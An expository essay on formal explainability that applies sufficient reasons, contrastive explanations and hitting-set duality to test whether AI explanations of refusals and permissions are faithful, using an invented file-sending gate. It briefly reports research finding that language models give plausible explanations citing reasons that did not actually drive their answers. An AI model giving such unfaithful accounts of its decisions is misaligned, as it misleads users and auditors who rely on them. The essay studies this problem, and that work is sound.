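# Sufficient reasons as a test of whether AI explanations of refusals and permissions are faithful

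## Who decides, who explains, and what a faithful explanation is

Software that handles requests either declines a request, which is a refusal, or allows it, which is a permission. For example, a chatbot declines to give instructions for making a poison, and a benefit agency's program rejects an applicant whose savings exceed the limit. Increasingly, a language model, an AI system that produces text, also writes a sentence or two explaining the decision. It matters whether the stated reason was the real one, because people act on it. An applicant changes whatever the letter mentioned and applies again, and an auditor reads the log to learn whether the rules work.

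Explainable AI studies why automated systems produce their outputs. Its mathematical branch, formal explainable AI, has an exact definition of a reason for a decision. Roughly, a reason is a smallest set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Researchers devised this definition for classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, and "refuse" and "allow" are two classes. Before anyone can use it to judge what language models say about refusals, they need to establish which component made the decision and what an explanation of that decision has to get right.

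### Three kinds of decider

The simplest decider is a gate, a software component that allows or denies a request by a fixed rule that someone can write down. The policy systems Cedar and OPA Gatekeeper use such rules to control which operations a program may perform and which software may run on a company's servers, and benefit agencies apply written rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) turns seven such rule systems into executable gates, each small enough for a computer to check every possible case. The rules combine in different ways. Cedar allows a request only if some permitting rule matches it and no forbidding rule does, while Gatekeeper rejects a request if any violation rule matches. Under the federal rules for public housing, a family is barred from admission if it has net assets above $100,000 or owns a home suitable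 to live in. Each of these is a factor, a fact about a request that the decision may depend on. Anyone who has the rule and the factors can work out the decision.

A safety classifier or filter inspects what goes into or comes out of a language model. Like a gate, it is a separate component, but its rule is a trained model that nobody can read off as a short list of conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an example in its June 2026 announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 came with classifiers, "separate AI systems" that look for misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they flagged a request as touching on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, or on distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch some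 harmless requests; they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. In such a hand-over, the system has refused the request to use Fable 5, even though the user still gets an answer from another model.

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2, flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no substitute answer. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic promised at launch that users would learn of every hand-over, but that promise did not cover every restriction. Fortune (2026) reported a day later that Anthropic had walked back a policy that covertly limited Fable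 5's use for AI research. A covert limit comes with no explanation whose faithfulness could be assessed.

The language model can also make the decision itself. Its developer trains it to decline certain requests, and it does so in the text it writes, without a separate component or a written rule that settles the matter. This can happen even in access control, where gates are the norm. *LLMAC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a small language model on an organization's access policies, so that the model produces both the decision to allow or deny and the explanation of it. The written policies still exist, but the model's learned version of them determines the decision.

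Outsiders can find these deciders hard to tell apart. A developer whose program calls Fable 5 receives the same stop signal, "refusal", whether a classifier blocked the request or the model declined it. Anthropic says in its guide to fallback billing that the two are distinct and that a separate category field shows which classifier was responsible.

### Explaining another component's decision, or one's own

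"Explanation" usually refers to either of two different tasks. In one, a language model explains a decision that another component made. This was the task in Arunkumar V's experiments, where models received a request, the gate's denial and, in most conditions, the policy text, and had to write two to four sentences for an audit log. The models had no part in the denial, so the explanation has to be faithful to the gate's rule as applied to the facts of the request, whatever went on inside the model as it wrote. When the prompt left out the policy text, the model had to explain a decision by a system it could not inspect, and could give the right reason only by inferring the rule from the request and the outcome.

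In the other task, the model explains its own decision. A faithful explanation must describe whatever in the model's computation led to the refusal, which may differ from the developer's published policy. For example, a model trained on a policy against weapons advice may refuse a question because of an alarming word that the policy doesn't mention. If the model then cites the policy, it describes the rule it was supposed to follow instead of what caused the refusal.

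In chat products, users can't easily tell which system makes a decision and which explains it, because they see a single assistant. If a classifier blocks a message and the user asks why, the model that replies may write "I declined because...", even though it did not make the decision and may know nothing about it. The classifier's own message also explains little. In Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the sample response for developers gives this explanation: "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." This identifies the policy area but not which part of the request or its accompanying files triggered the classifier, and the same documentation warns that benign security work can trigger this category. For refusals that fit no named category, the explanation field is empty.

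American credit law dealt with the same problem long before chatbots, because many lenders decide in stages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on notices to rejected applicants, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender scores an application by formula and then has a person review it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the scoring but fails the review must get reasons from the review, even if the formula used the same factors. If the score falls in a gray band between approval and denial and the review then ends in denial, the reasons must come from both stages. An accurate account of the wrong stage does not satisfy the rule, and there is no obvious reason to hold an AI system's explanations to a looser one.

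### Faithful, plausible and justified

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the decision really depended on. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew this distinction in the form that later work still cites. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate it with a language-processing system in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on explanations written by people, generates a text about it. The training makes the text resemble what a person would write but does not tie it to the decision. They also describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst case of all, since it has legal consequences.

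Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if readers understood the model well enough to check the explanation, they would not have needed one. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, as do comparisons with human-written explanations, which reflect people's ideas of what the model should have done. Even an explanation that helps its users can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though, by design, the highlighted text had nothing to do with the answer.

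An explanation of a refusal can go wrong in this way too. Suppose someone asks an assistant how to secure a home router and attaches a folder of notes, one of which contains a fragment of malicious code. A classifier blocks the request because of the fragment, but the assistant explains that advice on router security could help an attacker. Most people would find that plausible, but it is unfaithful, because the classifier would have allowed the same question without the folder. A user who believes the explanation will rephrase the question instead of removing the file.

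Whether the reasons given are good ones is a separate question. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favor an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*, 2016). In the entry's example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favor, but a corrupt minister may introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then cites child obesity in public, her explanation is unfaithful but justified, meaning that the reasons it gives support the decision. The entry also allows for reasons that explain an action without favoring it or having motivated anyone. These are enough for software, because we can ask what a gate's decision depended on without crediting the gate with motives.

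An explanation can easily be faithful without justifying the decision. Suppose a filter blocks every message containing the word "kill". A programmer asks how to kill a frozen process and is told that the filter blocked the message because it contains that word. This explanation is faithful, but it doesn't justify blocking the message. It is still very useful to the programmer because it exposes the bad rule and suggests a way around it. Similarly, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, credit law requires a lender to disclose the factor its scoring system actually used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if that factor's bearing on creditworthiness is unclear.

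Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) argue in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* that how good an explanation is also depends on what the listener already believes. For example, a user who knows that an account is suspended gains little from hearing it again. Such an explanation can still be faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that explanations could be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so must depart from what the model does on some inputs. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Their argument is strongest for large neural networks. When a gate with a handful of factors makes the decision, a short explanation of a single denial can include everything that mattered.

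They also spoke of an explanation reflecting the model's "true reasoning process", which requires more than reporting what the decision depended on. Two programs can make the same decision on every possible request but reach it by different steps, and a definition based only on which requests lead to which decisions cannot distinguish them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on an unstated assumption that models which always agree must reason alike. They listed the assumption without endorsing it. The difference between what a decision depends on and how it is reached is small for a gate whose rule is written out, but may not be small for a language model.

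The difficulty matters most for self-explanations, which a language model gives of its own output, and chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, collected both from the same models by asking in one condition for an answer followed by a justification and in the other for step-by-step reasoning first. The order affects what the text can reveal, because only reasoning written before the answer can influence it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, judge self-explanations to be highly plausible but "questionably faithful", and experiments have found models giving reasons that did not drive their answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model can get an answer wrong and still explain faithfully how it got there.

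### The file-sending gate

A small invented case makes these distinctions easier to test. An office assistant built on a language model can send files on a user's behalf, but before each send it must ask a gate for leave. The gate reads four yes/no factors:

- S: the account is suspended.
- D: the recipient is outside the company.
- C: the file is confidential.
- U: the user has approved the send.

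The gate denies the request if S holds, or if D and C hold and U does not. Otherwise it allows it. In logical notation, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

deny = S ∨ (D ∧ C ∧ ¬U)

Four yes/no factors make sixteen possible requests. The gate denies all eight that come from a suspended account. It also denies the request from an account in good standing to send a confidential file outside the company without approval. It allows the other seven. Three of the sixteen requests come up again later.

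| | S: suspended | D: outside recipient | C: confidential | U: approved | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | deny |
| Request 2 | no | yes | yes | no | deny |
| Request 3 | no | yes | yes | yes | allow |

Both grounds for denial apply to Request 1, but only the second applies to Request 2. Request 3 differs from Request 2 only in the user's approval.

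The gate returns only its decision, so the assistant has to tell the user why. After Request 2, it might write that confidential files may not go to recipients outside the company. That sounds like a rule an office would have, and a panel of readers would probably rate it highly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any check of an explanation be able to fail, since a check that cannot fail would approve almost anything. It cites some explanation methods that gave the same output after researchers had replaced the model's learned weights with random ones. Here we know the gate's rule and can inspect all sixteen requests, so a test need not rely on anyone's impression of the explanation. Could we use an exact definition of a reason to distinguish a faithful refusal explanation from one that only sounds right?

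## Sufficient reasons

The assistant's imagined reply to Request 2 was that confidential files may not go to recipients outside the company. That reply cites facts D and C. Request 3 shares both facts, but the gate allowed it because the user had approved the send. D and C were therefore not sufficient for the denial, and the explanation should also have mentioned the missing approval. Given all three facts, the gate denies the request whether or not the account is suspended.

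Together, the three facts are a sufficient reason for the denial. A sufficient reason is a set of factors that, kept at their actual values, fixes the decision whatever the others are, and that has no factor to spare. In symbols, let f be the decision function, which takes a request and returns "deny" or "allow". Let x be the actual request and X a set of factors. Then X is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if it passes two tests:

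1. Guarantee: every possible request y that agrees with x on all the factors in X has f(y) = f(x).
2. Minimality: no proper subset of X (X with one or more factors removed) passes the guarantee test.

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives a way to check whether a set X is minimal by testing X with each single factor removed. Adding a factor to a set only narrows the range of requests that agree with x, so if a set guarantees the decision, every larger set containing it does too. Therefore, if any proper subset of X guarantees the decision, so does at least one of the sets made by removing a single factor from X. A set of ten factors needs only ten checks, although it has 1,023 proper subsets.

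Request 1, where both grounds for denial apply, has two sufficient reasons: {S} and {D, C, not U}. {S} guarantees the denial because the gate denies every request from a suspended account. S can't be removed from this reason, because then nothing would be held fixed, and the gate allows some requests.

Only two requests share D, C and not U with Request 1, one from a suspended account and one from an account in good standing, and the gate denies both. All three factors are needed, because an account in good standing may send a confidential file inside the company without approval, an ordinary file outside it without approval, or a confidential file outside it with approval. There is no third sufficient reason. Any larger set containing S includes factors it doesn't need, and a set without S must guarantee denial even for accounts in good standing, which requires all three of the other factors.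 A denial is overdetermined when it has two or more sufficient reasons that share no factor, as this one does.

Permissions have sufficient reasons too. The gate allowed Request 3 for the reason {not S, U}. If the account is in good standing and the user has approved, the file may go anywhere. This reason includes the absence of a suspension, which few people would think to mention, but not D or C, the facts that made the request look risky.

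Darwiche and Hirth (2020) prove in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, which can be the empty set. For example, if a broken gate denies every request, no fact about the request affects the decision, and an explanation that cites one is wrong.

### Where the definition comes from

Logicians had the central idea in the 1950s, when W. V. Quine and others were looking for ways to simplify logical formulas. An implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that guarantees the formula is true. It is prime if removing any condition would break that guarantee. The gate's formula for "deny" has two prime implicants, S and D ∧ C ∧ ¬U. "Allow" has three: ¬S ∧ ¬D, ¬S ∧ ¬C and ¬S ∧ U. A sufficient reason is a prime implicant that is true of the case at hand. Request 3 satisfies only ¬S ∧ U, so that is the only sufficient reason for allowing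 it.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, brought this idea to machine learning under the name PI-explanation, for "prime implicant". They worked with classifiers that calculate a probability and output yes if it passes a threshold. They converted each classifier into a diagram of yes/no questions that gives exactly the same outputs, and computed the reasons from it. One of their classifiers predicted the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes. For one Republican, nine votes guaranteed the classification, regardless of the other seven. The nine included a yes on aid to El Salvador and a no on a ban on anti-satellite tests.

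Ignatiev and colleagues arrived at the same notion independently in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) and applied it to neural networks. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. Here the observation is the decision and the hypotheses are facts about the case, hence the name "abductive explanation" (AXp). Darwiche and Hirth wanted to distinguish the notion from other kinds of reason, so in 2020 they adopted the name "sufficient reason", which other researchers had already used. For classifiers with yes/no factors the three names are interchangeable, but *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) avoids "abductive explanation" because logicians also use it for something else.

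In *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2021) connect sufficient reasons with two philosophical accounts of explanation. Their example is Alice, a loan applicant who has a job and rents a flat in the city center. The classifier accepts only employed applicants who are male or own property, so it rejects her, and the sufficient reason is that she is not male and owns no property. In the deductive-nomological model, we explain a fact by deducing it from a law together with the circumstances; here the classifier's rule takes the place of the law. James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock instead require an explanation to rest on a relationship that stays stable when we intervene on the things it mentions. Sufficient reasons also involve stability, but here the decision has to stay the same when we change everything the explanation leaves out.

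The logician Francesca Poggiolesi started from an older tradition, running from Aristotle through Leibniz and Bolzano to Frege, that distinguishes proofs that show only that a conclusion is true from proofs that also show why. She devised rules of inference whose premises are the reasons why the conclusion holds. A version of these rules, applied to a classifier's formula and a particular case, produces all the sufficient reasons for the decision and nothing else. Her rules and the definition of a sufficient reason came from very different projects, so their agreement is some evidence that the definition captures what people mean by a reason why. The result covers only deciders whose rule is available as a formula.

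### Finding a reason by deletion

A simple procedure finds a sufficient reason for any decision. It starts with all the factors at their actual values and goes through them one by one, dropping a factor for good if the remaining factors would still guarantee the decision and keeping it otherwise. Marques-Silva traces this deletion procedure to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and notes that some authors find it implicit in work from the nineteenth century.

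For Request 1, suppose we try the factors in the order S, D, C, U:

| Factor tried | What would remain | Does it still guarantee denial? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | D, C, not U | yes | drop S |
| D | C, not U | no: the gate allows internal sends from accounts in good standing | keep D |
| C | D, not U | no: it allows ordinary files from such accounts | keep C |
| U | D, C | no: it allows approved sends from such accounts | keep U |

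The result is {D, C, not U}. One pass is enough because the set only shrinks, so a factor that we could not remove earlier will still be needed later.

If we start with D instead, we can drop it, because the suspension still guarantees the denial. We can drop C and U for the same reason, but then S has to stay, so the result is {S}. Of the 24 possible orders, the six that begin with S lead to {D, C, not U} and the other eighteen lead to {S}, because once D, C or U is dropped, only the suspension can guarantee the denial. A program that tried the factors in alphabetical order would report only the suspension whenever both grounds applied, so users would not learn that the file was also a problem. Both reasons are correct, but the arbitrary order in which the program tries the factors determines which one the user sees.

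The procedure can also start from an existing explanation, provided the facts it cites guarantee the decision. It then removes the facts that were not needed. According to Marques-Silva, researchers have used formal methods in this way to repair the output of less rigorous explanation tools.

The procedure does not always find the smallest sufficient reason, the one with the fewest factors. "Minimal" in the definition means only that no factor can be removed if the rest is to remain sufficient, so {D, C, not U} is minimal even though {S} has only one factor. Shih and colleagues describe a PI-explanation as the "smallest" set that makes the other features irrelevant, but their formal definition requires only that no proper subset does so. In their example, minimal sets differ in size. A university admits a student who has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance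 exam and has good grades. Work experience and good grades are one sufficient reason. Work experience, a first application and passing the exam are another, and a first application, passing the exam and good grades are a third.

Ignatiev and colleagues distinguish the two notions as subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). In their earlier paper, they treated the smallest explanations as the best, though far harder to compute. Brevity helps the reader but doesn't affect faithfulness. The three facts about the file guarantee the denial of Request 1 just as the suspension does.

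### How many reasons one decision can have

Suppose a gate denies any request that shows at least 10 of 20 warning signs, and a request arrives that shows all 20. Any ten of the signs guarantee the denial, but nine do not, since the other eleven might all have been absent. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the sets of ten signs, and there are 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 of them. Choosing the smallest does not narrow the options, because they are all the same size.

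The number of sufficient reasons depends on the request as well as the rule. Under the same rule, a request with exactly ten signs has one sufficient reason, and a request with eleven signs has eleven. The worst case also grows quickly with the number of factors. With 30 signs and a threshold of 15, a request that shows every sign has 155,117,520 sufficient reasons. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives the general count for majority rules over an odd number n of factors as the number of ways to choose ⌊n/2⌋ things from n, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down.

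A decision tree can also have a very large number of sufficient reasons for a single decision, even though it reaches each decision by a short series of questions. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves this with a tree in which every question concerns a different factor. In the worst case, each extra level raises the number of sufficient reasons from a to a² + a, so the count goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. A tree with 31 factors can thus decide a case after five questions and still have 1,806 sufficient reasons for the decision.

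Decisions in real data can also have many sufficient reasons. The congressman's classification as a Republican had 30, and the two shortest consisted of nine votes each. Few readers would want to read all 30, but the definition gives no basis for choosing just one to present.

### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth join all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or" and call the resulting condition the complete reason. For Request 1 it is S ∨ (D ∧ C ∧ ¬U), which is also the gate's whole rule for denials, because the request meets every ground in the rule. For Request 2 it is only D ∧ C ∧ ¬U, since suspension played no part. The complete reason thus includes every ground that was enough for the decision on a given request and leaves out grounds that apply only to other requests.

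The complete reason can be short even when the list of sufficient reasons is long. For the request with 20 warning signs, the complete reason is "at least 10 of these 20 signs are present", which covers all 184,756 sufficient reasons. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) notes more generally that a complete reason can encode exponentially many sufficient reasons without being exponentially long, depending on how we write it.

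Darwiche and Hirth use the complete reason to uncover bias that a single reason would hide. They imagine a university that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected factors, meaning that the decision should not depend on them. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her grades and exam result are one sufficient reason for her admission, and her grades and hometown are the other. If the university gives her only the first reason, the process looks unbiased. Her own admission is unbiased, since she would have got in from any town. But the second reason proves that the university will treat some pair of applicants differently because of their hometowns. For example, Heather and Nancy are both women with good grades who failed the exam, but only Heather gets in,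 because her hometown is rich and Nancy's is not.

In general, a decision is biased exactly when all of its sufficient reasons contain a protected factor. A classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has at least one sufficient reason that contains a protected factor. Any one reason for a biased decision will therefore contain a protected factor, but an auditor who sees only one reason for each decision, and only decisions like Lisa's, can miss the classifier's bias.

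Reading the rules one at a time can also miss reasons. Suppose a gate denies contractors' requests during office hours, and denies requests for payroll files outside office hours. A contractor asks for a payroll file at noon. Only the rule about contractors applies, and it gives the sufficient reason {contractor, office hours}. But {contractor, payroll file} is also a sufficient reason, even though neither rule mentions that combination, because one of the two rules would deny such a request at any hour. Darwiche and Hirth use a formula of this form to show that an earlier method of listing reasons, used by Shih and colleagues, was incomplete. Anyone who scores explanations by matching them against the rules that applied would wrongly mark down an explanation that cited the contractor and the payroll file.

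### What the definition requires of an explanation

As a standard, the definition requires the facts in an explanation to guarantee the decision and to include nothing superfluous. The guarantee rules out explanations that fit both outcomes. Marques-Silva reports that popular explanation tools, which rely on sampling and approximation, can produce such explanations. In one case, the same explanation was consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one. The assistant's reply to Request 2 has this defect, since it fits Request 3 equally well. A sufficient reason cannot have this defect, because the gate must treat any two requests that share a sufficient reason alike.

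The guarantee means little unless the explanation is also minimal. An explanation that cites every factor always passes the guarantee test, because only x itself matches x on every factor. "We denied this request because of all the facts about it" would therefore pass for any decision by any gate, but the user would not learn which facts mattered.

Less extreme padding is common, even in explanations that look like a transcript of the decision. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree for tic-tac-toe boards. On one board the tree checks five squares before it reaches its answer, but the answer is the same whenever X holds the top-right and bottom-right squares, whatever is on the other three. The obvious explanation, a list of all five squares, accurately records the steps but overstates what the answer depended on. Someone who wants to know how the program works may still prefer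 that list, although it scores lower under the definition.

When a decision has several sufficient reasons, a fair test of minimality has to consider how the explanation groups its facts. Suppose the assistant explains Request 1 by saying that the account is suspended and that, separately, the user has not approved sending this confidential file outside the company. Taken as one set, these four facts fail the test, because S alone is sufficient. But the explanation presents two reasons, each of which passes, and it is the best explanation available. A fact that belongs to no sufficient reason does count against an explanation. For example, if the assistant justified the denial of Request 2 partly by the account's good standing, it would be citing a fact that did not contribute to the denial.

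Both tests also depend on which requests count as possible. Suppose the company's software prevents suspended users from approving anything. Then S and U never occur together, so approval alone guarantees permission, and the sufficient reason for allowing Request 3 shrinks from {not S, U} to {U}. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) ignores combinations that cannot occur. This gives shorter reasons, but a reader who doesn't know about the restriction may wrongly conclude that approval would be enough even if the account were suspended.

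The standard is weakest where a decision has several reasons and the explanation gives only one. "Your account is suspended" passes both tests as an explanation of Request 1. But a user who gets the account reinstated and tries again is making Request 2, which the gate also denies. Arunkumar V found the same problem in an explanation by Google's language model Gemma-4-12B. A family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. The model explained that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation, but it didn't mention the home. If the family brought its assets below the limit and applied again, it would still be ineligible because of the home.

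In Arunkumar V's version of the housing rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations of facts that lead to a denial have two or more sufficient reasons. These are possible applications, so the figures don't show how often real families are in that position. Darwiche and Hirth say that a decision was made "because" of certain facts only if those facts are its sole sufficient reason. By that rule, the assistant could tell the user that the gate denied Request 2 because the file was confidential, the recipient was outside the company and the user had not approved. The suspension was not the only sufficient reason for denying Request 1, so the assistant could call it a reason for the denial but could not say that the gate denied the request because of it.

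## Necessary factors and the changes that would reverse a decision

"Your account is suspended" is a sufficient reason for the denial of Request 1, but it doesn't identify what would have to change for the file to be sent. People who ask why something happened often want to know why something else didn't happen instead. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes sufficient reasons, which answer "Why was this denied?", from contrastive explanations, which answer "Why wasn't it allowed?"

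A contrastive explanation is a set of factors whose change can reverse the decision, and from which none can be dropped. With f again as the decision function and x as the actual request, a set of factors Y is a contrastive explanation for f(x) if it passes two tests:

1. Reversal: some possible request y agrees with x on all the factors outside Y and has f(y) ≠ f(x).
2. Minimality: no proper subset of Y passes the reversal test.

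The guarantee test for a sufficient reason covers every request that shares certain facts with x, while the reversal test needs only one request, which may differ from x only within Y. Request 2, the unapproved send of a confidential file outside the company, has three contrastive explanations: {D}, {C} and {U}. The user could reverse the decision by sending the file to a colleague (D), sending an ordinary file (C) or approving the send (U).

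A factor is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason for the decision. Request 2 has only one sufficient reason, {D, C, not U}, so all three of its members are necessary. Request 1 has no necessary factor, because its two sufficient reasons, {S} and {D, C, not U}, have no factor in common.

We can tell whether a factor is necessary without listing the sufficient reasons. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that a factor is necessary exactly when changing it alone can reverse the decision. If no such change reverses the decision, the other factors together guarantee it, so they contain a sufficient reason that leaves this factor out. Otherwise, every sufficient reason must include the factor. In the request that shows all 20 warning signs when ten are enough for denial, removing any one sign leaves 19. No sign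 is therefore necessary, and we can establish this without going through the 184,756 sufficient reasons.

A decision can also lack a necessary factor when its reasons overlap. Huang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns yes if at least two of three conditions hold. When all three hold, each pair is a sufficient reason. Any two pairs share a condition, but no condition is in all three pairs.

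### Other meanings of "necessary" and "sufficient"

Papers use these terms differently. *Unifying Formal Explanations* uses "sufficient reason" and "contrastive reason" much as above, but Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call a contrastive explanation a "necessary reason". As shown below, {S, D} is a contrastive explanation for the denial of Request 1, so in their terms it is a necessary reason, although neither S nor D is a necessary factor. At least one of the two facts must stay as it is for the denial to stand.

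*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) departs further from the usage here. It defines a "sufficient reason" against a decision as a set of values that leads to another decision. If a bank rejects Alice because she earns $20,000, and would have accepted her at $35,000, then the income of $35,000 is a sufficient reason against the rejection. In Request 2, the term would cover the user's approval, which the request lacks. The paper defines a "necessary reason" as a part of the actual case whose absence would change the decision. This is close to a contrastive explanation, but for a single case the paper requires that every way of changing those facts would change the decision, while a contrastive explanation requires only one that would.

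The difference matters only for factors with more than two values, because a yes/no factor can change in only one way. Darwiche and Ji describe a college's program that rejects an applicant with a low SAT score, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. One contrastive explanation consists of the grade average and the essay. The program would admit the applicant with high grades and a passed essay, but would still reject them with low grades and a passed essay, although both facts had changed. Darwiche and Ji therefore add that the facts must change "properly", but the explanation does not specify how.

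Amgoud and Cooper object that reasons which guarantee only that some change exists, without specifying it, are "of no use to a human user". This seems too harsh in the college example, since an applicant would already know that the grades should go up. Under their stricter notion, some decisions have no necessary reason. For example, one of their classifiers recommends where to take a friend. On a freezing day, it recommends the cinema for a friend who likes reading. Hot weather would change this to the beach, and a taste for skiing would change it to the mountains, but neither mild weather nor a taste for climbing would change it. Even changing both facts at once can leave the recommendation the same. An explanation of this recommendation therefore has to state both the fact that would need to change and its new value.

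### Why the two kinds of explanation determine each other

A decision's contrastive explanations can be worked out from its sufficient reasons, and vice versa. The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of factors that share at least one factor with every sufficient reason, and the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one factor with every contrastive explanation. This result is called hitting-set duality, because a hitting set is a set that shares a member with every set in a collection.

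The duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations comes from Raymond Reiter's 1987 paper *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, which concerns devices that do not behave as designed. A conflict set is a group of components that cannot all be working, given what the device did. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the behavior. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. Marques-Silva shows how to apply this to decisions. We treat each factor as a component that "works" if it keeps its actual value, and we suppose that the opposite decision was observed. A minimal conflict set is then a sufficient reason, because those factors cannot all keep their values if the decision went the other way. A diagnosis is a contrastive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues derived the duality for classifiers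 from Reiter's theorem.

A direct proof takes only a few lines:

1. Changing factors in Y can reverse the decision exactly when the factors outside Y do not guarantee it. This restates the reversal test.
2. A set of factors guarantees the decision exactly when it contains a sufficient reason. If it guarantees the decision, the deletion procedure will shrink it to a sufficient reason; if it contains one, the extra factors do no harm.
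3. So Y can reverse the decision exactly when no sufficient reason lies wholly outside Y. In other words, Y must share a factor with every sufficient reason.

The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of factors that can reverse the decision, which gives the first half of the duality. The second half follows in the same way. A set X guarantees the decision exactly when the factors outside X cannot reverse it, that is, when they contain no contrastive explanation. This is true exactly when X shares a factor with every contrastive explanation. The minimal sets that do so are the sufficient reasons.

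We can check the result on Request 1. A set that shares a factor with both {S} and {D, C, not U} must contain S and at least one of D, C and U. By the duality, the contrastive explanations are therefore {S, D}, {S, C} and {S, U}. The gate's rule gives the same result. Once the account is reinstated, the file can go to a colleague, an ordinary file can go outside, or the confidential file can go outside with approval. No smaller change works, because reinstating the account only turns Request 1 into Request 2, and changing the other three factors has no effect while the account is suspended. Conversely, a set that shares a factor with all three pairs must contain either S or all of D, C and U, so the sets with nothing superfluous are the two sufficient reasons.

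| | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations | Necessary factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | deny | {S}; {D, C, not U} | {S, D}; {S, C}; {S, U} | none |
| Request 2 | deny | {D, C, not U} | {D}; {C}; {U} | D, C, U |
| Request 3 | allow | {not S, U} | {S}; {U} | S, U |

Both lists are also present in the complete reason, the formula that joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". For Request 1, ordinary algebra turns it into a series of conditions joined with "and":

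S ∨ (D ∧ C ∧ ¬U) = (S ∨ D) ∧ (S ∨ C) ∧ (S ∨ ¬U)

The left side lists the sufficient reasons and the right side lists the contrastive explanations. Darwiche and Ji prove that this holds in general, provided we simplify both sides fully.

A decision can have far fewer contrastive explanations than sufficient reasons. The decision tree with 31 factors and 1,806 sufficient reasons for a single decision has at most 31 contrastive explanations for it. For the outcome to change, the case has to end at a different leaf of the tree, so the facts that keep it off the path to that leaf must change. Darwiche and Ji use this to show that there are never more contrastive explanations than leaves with another outcome. This tree has 32 leaves, and at least one of them gives the actual outcome. According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, a program can therefore list all of a tree's contrastive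 explanations efficiently, even when there are too many sufficient reasons to list.

Gates with separate prohibitions often have more contrastive explanations than sufficient reasons. If a request breaks four unrelated rules, each with three conditions, the refusal has four sufficient reasons. It has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 contrastive explanations, since the requester has to pick one condition of each rule to change. In this case, the four reasons are better to put in a letter than the 81 explanations.

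However, the two lists always mention the same factors. Marques-Silva notes that, by the duality, a factor belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of factors that can be changed together to reverse the decision.

### When no single change helps

When a denial is overdetermined, changing one factor can break at most one of its separate sufficient reasons, and the others are each still enough for the denial. So no factor is necessary, and every contrastive explanation has at least as many factors as there are separate reasons.

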